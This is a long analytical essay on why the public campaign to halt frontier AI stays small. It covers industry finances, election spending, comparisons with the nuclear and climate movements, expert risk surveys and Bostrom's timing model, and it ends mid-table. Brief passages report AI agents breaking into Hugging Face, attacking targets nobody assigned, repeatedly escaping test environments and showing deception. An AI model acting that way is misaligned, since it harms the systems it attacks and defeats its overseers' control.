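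A radical flank can help the rest of a movement. Rogers points to Insulate Britain, whose members angered the public by blocking major roads. Social Change Lab found that they also drew enormous attention to home insulation, and more moderate groups then won changes in policy. But Rogers warns that violence can taint everyone in a movement. Leicht adds that moderates benefit only when people can clearly tell them apart from the radicals.

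AI campaigners have had trouble meeting that condition. In the replies to Elmore's post, one effective altruist blamed PauseAI for interrupting a talk and calling the speaker a murderer, then discovered that Stop AI had done it. Elmore complained that Stop AI had in effect stolen her group's name. Someone who follows these debates confused the two groups, so people who only glance at headlines probably will too.

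### A break with Anthropic

Many insiders placed their hopes in Anthropic, which presents itself as the careful competitor. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety published a statement that called it "not a safe AI company". The signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's report, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. Advocates of the inside strategy had wanted something close to those commitments, a company's promise to stop if its own models became too dangerous.

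In 2023 Anthropic's chief executive signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning about extinction. Three and a half years later the same organisation was collecting signatures against his company, which is good evidence that the alliance between safety advocates and AI companies is weakening. Grace's colleagues had thought that asking for a slowdown would lose them useful allies. Advocates who no longer see the companies as allies don't have that reason to keep quiet.

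The organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, but the signatories are not a new coalition for a halt. They include Max Tegmark, whose institute wants to prohibit superintelligence, and the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long doubted that AI threatens human survival. Some are accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster.

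## How much do business and government interests hold back a halt?

A halt to frontier AI would cost some of the world's richest companies and investors a great deal of money, and armed forces would lose tools they expect to have. These interests make a halt much harder to win, but they probably don't explain why the campaign is small. Oil companies and weapons makers were powerful too, and the climate and nuclear campaigns still drew enormous crowds.

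### Who would lose from a halt

Anthropic shows how much a single company has at stake. In November 2026 it disclosed $895.4 billion in commitments to buy or lease computing capacity and other infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments outside that total. Anthropic could avoid some of the spending, because $213.8 billion of the commitments have contractual conditions or termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The company would have trouble escaping the remaining commitments, about $680 billion, if governments ordered a halt.

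Anthropic's first large infrastructure payments are due soon. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026) puts them at $69.8 billion for the year from 30 September. At last quarter's rate, the company would bring in about $68 billion over a year, slightly less than those payments alone. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that it was making an operating loss again.

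A halt would not ruin Anthropic at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share prospectus, counted $131 billion on hand, and the company could probably go on selling its existing models. But Anthropic has ordered computers assuming that its sales will keep growing quickly. Mowshowitz also concluded that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Even the narrow ban on recursive self-improvement that Representative Casar wants would therefore threaten the plan.

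Many people outside the industry would share the losses. Pension funds own shares in companies that build AI, such as Google's parent Alphabet, so a halt could shrink their members' savings. The American economy also depends partly on building data centres. Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) that investment driven by AI, along with consumer spending, had helped to raise the government's estimate of growth. A president who ordered a halt would risk some of that growth to prevent a disaster that most voters have seen no sign of.

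Armed forces have a different interest, because a general who expects a rival country to keep building AI has a strong reason to oppose any halt that does not bind the rival. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, though these sums are small compared with the companies' commercial revenue.

### Election spending on both sides

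AI companies and their investors entered electoral politics in August 2025 by launching Leading the Future, a super PAC. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The group supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

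Leading the Future started with more than $100 million but reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. By mid-October it had spent $28.4 million and had just over $20 million left, according to Hashim and Irwin. Those two sums add up to about half the launch figure, which may have included pledges that donors never paid. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, cancelled a second donation of $25 million after his staff objected.

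Supporters of stricter AI rules spent more than many observers expected. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reported that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the 2026 elections. One donor, the cryptocurrency investor Jacob Eliosoff, said he gave money because he had seen the early fundraising of Leading the Future, an industry-funded group, and feared that candidates would be too frightened to speak about AI.

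The published totals are easy to confuse because they cover different groups and periods, and several of them overlap.

| What the total covers | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together | $250 million | White |
| AI super PACs on both sides, in 68 House and Senate seats | $79 million | Stan |
| The two largest AI networks, primaries only | $50.7 million | Sledge |
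| AI safety groups and individual donors, to mid-October | $48 million | Curi |
| Leading the Future, to mid-October | $28.4 million | Hashim and Irwin |

The $250 million is a poor measure of the AI industry's spending. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, attributed $170 million of it to cryptocurrency companies, which wanted other things from Congress.

The most expensive AI contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two main networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent about $8 million to defeat him. Most of the rest came from Public First, which wants stronger safeguards and whose donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety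 and has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

After that race, the AI committees became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The largest exception was South Carolina, where groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.1 million to $4.8 million, depending on the count, on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won.

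In Michigan, the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed won a Senate seat three weeks after calling for a ban on superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, reported that Alliance for a Better Future had spent just over $1 million to help his Republican opponent. That group campaigns for AI safeguards, so people who want safeguards are not necessarily allies of those who want a ban.

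These results show that a candidate can oppose the industry and win, but they are weak evidence that AI decided the races. Democrats won control of Congress, which *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes partly to anger about data centres. But most Republicans backed by either AI camp lost, including an Alabama Republican on whom Public First spent $960,000 in the primary and who lost in November. A general swing against Republicans would produce the same pattern.

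Almost none of this money was for a halt. Public First wants safeguards, and Amodei opposes stopping AI development. A few candidates in 2026 wanted development to stop, but no large election fund was devoted to electing them.

### Oil companies and weapons makers

Oil and gas companies have had far more revenue to defend than AI companies do. The International Energy Agency estimates that their revenues have averaged close to $3.5 trillion a year since 2018. The sociologist Robert Brulle found that organisations spent more than $2 billion lobbying Congress on climate change between 2000 and 2016, or about $120 million a year. Fossil fuel companies, utilities and transport firms did most of this spending, greatly outspending environmental groups.

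Lobbying by AI companies started much smaller. OpenAI disclosed $1.76 million of federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic disclosed $720,000. Meta disclosed about $24 million, though it lobbies on many subjects besides AI. The companies have grown a great deal since then, so they probably spend more now.

The oil industry also encouraged people to doubt the danger. Exxon's scientists began predicting global warming in the late 1970s, and their projections proved largely accurate, but for years the company stressed how uncertain the science was. In 1998 a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute drafted a plan to persuade ordinary citizens of the uncertainties in climate science. This work may well have delayed the climate movement, since people who think experts disagree have less reason to march. But millions of people joined the climate strikes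 of 2019, when the industry was still rich and still lobbying.

Nuclear campaigners faced the laboratories that designed the weapons as well as the companies that built them. In 1978, when President Carter wanted a complete ban on nuclear tests, the directors of the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories told him they needed tests to keep the stockpile reliable. One of them, Harold Agnew, later said they had changed Carter's mind. The freeze would have ended testing and stopped production of the B-1 bomber. Its manufacturer, Rockwell, had subcontractors in 48 states, so nearly every senator had constituents who worked on it.

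President Reagan opposed the freeze campaign too. In October 1982 he said that people who wanted to weaken America were behind it, much as President Trump now talks of a "conspiracy" against AI. By then the march to Central Park had taken place, and a month later freeze proposals won almost everywhere they were on the ballot. The campaign's opponents had not kept the crowds small, though they later defeated it in Congress.

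### What company heads said in September 2026

The AI industry is unusual because some of its leaders publicly warn that their product could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic tells potential investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Others in the industry reject the idea. Andreessen wrote in 2023 that it was "a profound category error" to think AI would decide to kill humanity, and he later helped fund Leading the Future.

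Four days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) called for slower AI progress. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had worked together to attack targets nobody had given them. He worried that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

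He was not asking for a halt. Pacing, he wrote, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". It means giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it. His plan has three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for its rivals.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei said this would need government support.
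3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check that the other side is complying.

The other company heads replied the same day. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right", and Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", according to Berkowitz (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed, and Altman promised to admit outside evaluators. The four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, but none of the replies included a promise to stop training a model.

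Companies can stop without anyone's permission, at least briefly. In late September, Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) linked to a story that OpenAI was pausing training for the second time because its agents had again escaped a test environment. OpenAI also said it would not go public this year while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). These were real sacrifices, but pausing for a few weeks to fix a security problem is much less than campaigners want.

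In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He thinks the 2023 pause letter made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. But he considers today's models much more informative, so he thinks an extra year or two of safety research could be very useful.

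That promise is hard to test because Anthropic would decide for itself whether it had lost faith in its own work. It is also weaker than the promise of a conditional pause that Stop the AI Race wants from every company head.

### The antitrust suit and the leaked bill

Amodei's second step met a legal challenge within a week. On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of all paying subscribers. They argued that the public exchange of 12 September amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, and that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, took the danger seriously, telling the Associated Press that AI "could kill us all" if companies controlled safety through private deals.

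The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking the government for rules or an antitrust exemption. Amodei had asked for a "narrow waiver" to cover some safety conversations, while Altman said OpenAI could begin without one. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), from the US Chamber of Commerce, reported that most of the experts consulted opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Antitrust law gives companies a legitimate reason not to agree on a slowdown with their rivals, but it can also serve as an excuse. It does not stop any company from slowing down alone. The companies say they cannot risk doing that, and the government, which could slow them all down, is unwilling to. Trump rejected the calls for regulation and blamed exaggerated concerns on "very negative forces", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

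Anthropic's lobbying also fell short of its leader's public warnings. On the day of Amodei's September essay, its head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called for a national law with the power to block advanced models that prove unsafe. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would not have required evaluators to be licensed, and it would have overridden some state laws.

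Safety advocates called Anthropic's leaked draft bill weaker than the main bill before Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that Anthropic described the wording on state laws as "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. In November, Amodei published principles for legislation that include "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic may have moved towards stronger rules because of the backlash, or it may have planned to propose them anyway.

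### Do the warnings help campaigners or disarm them?

AI executives' warnings arguably help campaigners, who no longer have to persuade people that the danger is imaginable when the people selling the product say it is. A legislator who proposes limiting the speed of AI development can quote Anthropic's chief executive in support. Oil executives rarely helped climate campaigners in this way, but Reagan's officials helped the nuclear freeze campaign similarly when they talked about surviving a nuclear war.

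But those officials also refused the freeze, which gave campaigners an opponent. Amodei and Altman alarm people and then say they agree that something must be done. A worried person can reasonably conclude that the experts are dealing with it, as many people did after the test ban treaty of 1963. The word "pacing" makes that conclusion easier to reach because it sounds like what most Americans told pollsters they want, but under pacing companies can keep training larger models.

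The warnings also make some people suspicious. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said that Amodei was making the case for concentrating power in Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomed parts of the essay but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and argued that the industry should not police itself. People who think the warnings are marketing may dismiss the danger as well as the company.

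The timing of events in September does not show whether executives had reassured people. Only about two dozen people attended the rally in San Francisco five days after Amodei's essay, but earlier rallies there were also small, and Coxon's post came so close to the essay that nobody can separate their effects. The warnings probably help campaigners win arguments and sign-ups more than they help draw crowds to rallies.

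### How much do these interests explain?

Money and power explain much of why governments have not ordered a halt, but much less of why so few people demand one in public. Leading the Future spent its money on candidates, and there is little sign that anyone has spent heavily to keep people away from PauseAI's rallies. When the industry openly attacked a politician, the attack drew attention to AI and brought in new donors for the other side.

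Business interests may have a stronger effect on who is available to lead a campaign. AI companies offer very high pay and a chance to work on safety to many of the people who understand the danger best. An employee who fears the technology but keeps her savings in company shares would lose much of them if a halt succeeded. The physicists who started the nuclear campaign had left a wartime project and had no financial stake in the bomb. But most of the people who protested against nuclear weapons in Central Park were not physicists, and AI companies employ only a tiny fraction of the people who tell pollsters they are worried about AI.

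If rich companies kept protests small, protests should be larger where those companies have less influence. San Francisco, where many of their employees live, has indeed had smaller marches than London. But most countries have no frontier AI company, and none of those countries is known to have had a large march against AI.

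## Is the campaign small because the case for a halt is weak?

Sceptics say the campaign is small because most people sensibly decline to march against a danger that nobody has shown to exist. Some also argue that a halt would lead to deaths, or that talk of extinction mainly helps the companies it is meant to restrain.

### A danger nobody has observed

Physicists knew what an atomic bomb would do to a city because the United States had dropped them on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Climate scientists can measure carbon dioxide and temperature, and the physics that links them dates from the nineteenth century. Predictions of an AI catastrophe concern machines that nobody has built yet, so they rest mainly on reasoning.

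The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this argument at length in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously but gradually, with people in control. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that the word does not mean mundane or predictable.

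Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes a disaster by pursuing something nobody intended, a "speculative" risk. They think it is like the risk from the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was bound either to hit or to miss, and further measurements settled which. Similarly, they think the true risk of AI catastrophe may be zero, and research could show whether it is. An estimate that nuclear war has a 10% chance of happening in the next decade is different, because it depends on events that have not happened yet and observation will not settle it.

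They doubt the danger because of how organisations adopt technology. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A system has to do minor jobs reliably before anyone trusts it with major ones, so one that took instructions too literally would fail early. They acknowledge that leading models already show some deception, but they consider deception an engineering problem and think AI can help detect it.

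The psychologist Steven Pinker questions the idea of superintelligence itself. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) quotes his argument that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to people to machines. He adds that any intelligent system solves some problems better than others and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), Pinker ridicules a scenario in which AI cures most diseases and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

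Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write that scenario, replied that each generation of GPT has been more intelligent than the last in any ordinary sense of the word. He also pointed out that Pinker had doubted in 2023 that AI would improve exponentially. Alexander has predicted AI's abilities better than Pinker has. But a machine that can prove theorems will not necessarily try to kill anyone, so Pinker could still be right about the danger.

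### What do AI researchers think?

Climate campaigners can say that scientists agree with them. In 2009 Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman published a survey of 3,146 earth scientists, and the active climate specialists in it were almost unanimous. The closest equivalent for AI is a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Kauk (2026) reports the spread of answers to that survey's general question about extinction in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

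| | Climate survey, 2009 | AI survey, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 3,146 earth scientists, including 77 active climate specialists | 1,321 AI researchers |
| Question | Is human activity a significant factor in changing global temperatures? | How likely is future AI to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? |
| Result | Yes: 82% of all respondents and 97% of the specialists | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
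| Disagreement | Two of the 77 specialists did not say yes | The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70% |

The AI researchers agree much less than the climate scientists do, but they had to answer a harder question. The climate scientists had to identify the cause of a change already under way, while the AI researchers had to estimate the probability that humans will lose control. Climate scientists would probably disagree widely too if asked how likely warming is to destroy civilisation.

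Grace and colleagues also found that 70% of respondents wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. But of the 671 who answered a question about public concern over future risks, 55% said that concern came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Many researchers seem to want more safety work but think the public's fears are exaggerated, which gives little support to a halt.

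The survey may overstate researchers' concern. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main scientific association, was one of about 20,000 people invited but declined because he thought many of the questions assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective. If other sceptics also declined for this reason, the sample leaned towards worried researchers. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader says that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust its methods are.

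*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about the subject may alarm people, or people who are already alarmed may be more likely to study it.

Individual estimates differ even more. The same paper contrasts Yann LeCun, who considers the risk effectively zero, with Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists estimates from autumn 2026, including about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

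Narayanan and Kapoor say such estimates have no sound basis. An insurer can count past car accidents and a poker player can calculate the odds, but nobody has a record of similar events or a precise model for AI catastrophe. They are right that the estimates deserve little confidence, but for the same reason, nobody can be confident that the risk is close to zero.

### Does caution require certainty?

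People who want a halt say they do not need to prove that a catastrophe will happen. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the 2023 survey, in which 38% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome once AI can outperform humans at every task. A risk of that size to everyone alive would justify expensive precautions, even if a catastrophe is unlikely.

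Governments accepted a similar principle on climate change in the 1992 framework convention, agreeing that "lack of full scientific certainty" was no reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible damage. Two years earlier, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had said that unequivocal detection of the enhanced greenhouse effect was unlikely for a decade or more. Climate negotiators had established physics to rely on, which AI campaigners lack, but they agreed to the convention before the observations were conclusive.

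Narayanan and Kapoor reply that precaution can also do harm, because limiting powerful AI to a few organisations would concentrate power and leave society dependent on a single line of defence. They also think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, describes how the US government once restricted encryption software because criminals might use it, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Encryption later made online banking possible.

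Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society better at withstanding attacks and accidents. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, pay people to report software flaws, and help hospitals and power grids test their own security. These measures would help even if the threat did not come from AI. But they admit that the US government has been poor at this sort of work, which their alternative depends on.

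Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that the risks of AI come mainly from its use and not from its development, but the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, before anyone had trusted the OpenAI models with important work. However, Hugging Face contained it without help, much as they would have hoped. The break-in made the danger less speculative than it was in 2025, though breaking into a company is still far from ending human civilisation. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's belief that people can control AI without first giving it the right goals, and the break-in did not settle that dispute.

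### The lives lost to delay

A halt could also lead to deaths that superintelligence might have prevented. Bostrom, who warned of the dangers of superintelligence in his 2014 book, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that building it is like having risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that served human purposes might cure fatal diseases and even reverse ageing.

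His simplest model compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left to live. With it, everyone who survives would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

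This is true for any risk below about 97%. The general version allows life to become better as well as longer:

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

Here *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of life before and after.

The result depends largely on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the highest risk worth taking would fall from 97% to 33%. The table applies his first formula to two levels of risk.

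| Chance that everyone dies | Years left if AI succeeds | Average years if built now | More than 40? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,400 | 1,120 | Yes |
| 20% | 60 | 48 | Yes |
| 20% | 45 | 36 | No |
| 80% | 1,400 | 280 | Yes |
| 80% | 60 | 12 | No |

Few campaigners propose never building superintelligence under any conditions, so it is more useful to compare building it now with building it later. Waiting is worthwhile if safety research reduces the risk quickly enough to make up for the people who die in the meantime. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show that the best delay depends heavily on the starting risk and the pace of research. If research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months when the risk starts at 20% and more than nine years when it starts at 50%. If the risk starts at 20% and research does not reduce it, waiting only leads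 to more deaths.

Bostrom's model probably overstates the harm of a short pause. In it, everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, so a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20% to about 18%. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. At that rate, the risk would only have to fall to about 19.4%. So even on his terms, a one-year pause could be worthwhile if researchers used it well. Bostrom favours a brief pause, but only after developers have the capability and before they release it widely, and he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

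The model also counts only people who are alive now. Commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the online forum LessWrong, one reader objected that ordinary people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another pointed out that superintelligence might bring permanent servitude, which could be worse than death. Bostrom answered that he was examining one moral perspective and would not endorse it as the whole truth. In earlier work, he had found that very long delays can be justified if future generations count and the delay lowers the risk of extinction. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, called the acceleration he saw in the paper "abhorrent".

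### Who benefits from talk of extinction?

Other critics think the fear of extinction is useful to the AI industry. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares AI executives with the tobacco executives who met in New York in 1953. The cigarette companies responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies instead talk about enormous future dangers, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and makes the companies look like the only ones able to control what they have made.

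Kayser-Bril's main example is Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. In September 2023 she repeated the warning about extinction that AI executives had signed, and moments later she praised voluntary American rules that the companies had designed. A few months afterwards, he says, she pushed to weaken the AI Act. He doubts that the executives planned this in secret and thinks they more likely noticed that the message worked.

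In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball complains that journalists hardly questioned where the September 2026 warnings came from because they assumed that the people who build the technology know best. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *The Discourse on Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence* blames wealthy donors as well, and says the panic distracts from biased algorithms, privacy and the public's role in decisions about AI.

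This argument is a good reason to be suspicious when a company offers to protect the public from its own product, but it explains less well why people fear AI. Ball himself notes that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak more freely about the danger. If the companies hoped to avoid regulation, they failed, because the final AI Act includes duties for makers of general-purpose models that were not in the Commission's first draft in 2021. In the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about catastrophe did not make people less worried about present harms.

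Present and future harms may also have a common cause. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* objects to giving "ruthless private companies" so much power over the future, whether or not AI leads to extinction. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the dispute between people worried about present harms and people worried about future ones as a conflict of identities. The computer scientist Cal Newport fits neither group. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he denies that Anthropic or OpenAI can build superintelligence but still thinks the attempt is dangerous. A person can therefore reject the extinction scenario and still want the companies restrained, though not necessarily by a halt.

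### Does a better argument draw a bigger crowd?

Whether a halt is right is a separate question from why so few people march for one. If few people marched because the argument for a halt is weak, those who accept the argument should be much more active. But voters who think AI will probably cause human extinction are hardly more likely than others to rank AI among their top issues, and very few of them protest.

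The nuclear campaign is a useful comparison because its central facts were never in doubt. The warhead totals below are rough historical estimates.

| Year | Nuclear warheads worldwide | Protest |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 25,000 | 50,000 women in sixty American cities |
| 1964 | 35,000 | 25 delegates at a Student Peace Union convention |
| 1982 | Just under 60,000 | Up to 1 million people in New York |
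| 1988 | Over 60,000 | About 60,000 people in New York |
| 2026 | 12,000 | No comparable march |

Between 1961 and 1964 the world's nuclear arsenals grew by about 40% while the movement against them collapsed. Between 1982 and 1988 the arsenals changed little, but the crowd in Central Park shrank by up to 94%. The 25 students of 1964 were poor evidence that 35,000 warheads were harmless, and a rally of two dozen people outside an AI company is equally poor evidence that AI is harmless.

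The number of warheads indicates how bad a nuclear war could be, but Boyer found that people responded mainly to the likelihood of one. Protest does not closely follow expert judgements of likelihood either. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists expresses its view of the danger as minutes to midnight on its Doomsday Clock. The clock stood at four minutes during the great march of 1982 and has stood at less than two since January 2020, but crowds that large have not returned. The two readings are not strictly comparable, because the Bulletin now also considers climate change and other threats when it sets the clock.

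The quality of the argument may matter more to institutions than to individual marchers. The Catholic bishops who wrote about nuclear weapons in 1983 could take for granted that a hydrogen bomb would kill people. A church taking a position on halting AI has to choose between Hinton's judgement of the danger and Narayanan's, and it can reasonably wait for the experts to agree. Disagreement among AI researchers may therefore deprive today's campaigners of the support of whole congregations, which strengthened the nuclear freeze campaign.

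## Can a technology pursued in many places be stopped?

A common argument against a halt is that too many people are building AI for anyone to stop it. If one developer stops, its rivals carry on, so the danger remains and the cautious developer loses its influence. On this view, protesting against any single company is futile even if the company gives in. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. When many groups can each take the same risk, the least cautious group may decide for everybody.

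The count overstates the problem, because few of those programmes could afford to train a frontier model, and most of the companies that can are American or Chinese. Even a halt by one country would give the world some time, though this would help only if somebody used it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants a halt, estimates that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but everyone else continued, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years.

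Nuclear and climate campaigners also faced the objection that a technology pursued in many places can't be stopped, and they still drew enormous crowds, so the objection cannot by itself explain why AI protests are small. It may be a bigger problem for a protest outside a company's office, because no company can stop AI development worldwide on its own. Stop the AI Race avoids this problem by asking for conditional promises.

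### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic once made a promise to pause that did not depend on what its rivals did. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each level needed. Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

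Version 3.0 of the policy, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive told Time that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

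Anthropic (2026) gave reasons besides competition in its announcement. It said it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one of its thresholds. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials might have settled the question, but more powerful models were available by the time they finished. The company also complained that governments had moved slowly.

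Stronger models would also need some safeguards that no single company could provide. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Under its old policy, Anthropic might have had to stop for years if it could not meet such a standard, but it changed the policy before reaching that point.

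In place of the pause, Anthropic now publishes what it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" safety goals, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also lists the precautions it will take regardless of what others do, and separately those it thinks the whole industry should take. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some had stopped believing any laboratory's safety promises.

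The episode is good evidence that a company will not restrict itself for long if its competitors do not, but weaker evidence that a halt binding all of them would fail. Every developer can give Anthropic's reason for continuing, and if they all do, the race goes on even if each would prefer that everyone stopped.

### Two countries decide whether to race

A made-up example similar to Katja Grace's game shows how this can happen, and how inspection could help. Two countries each choose to halt AI development or race. If both halt, each gets 0.6, the value of a safe world without the benefits of superintelligence. If only one races, it gets 1, or 0 if there is a catastrophe, which has probability *q*, and the other gets 0. If both race, each is equally likely to win, so each gets (1 − *q*)/2 on average.

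| Your choice | Your result if the rival halts | Your result if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
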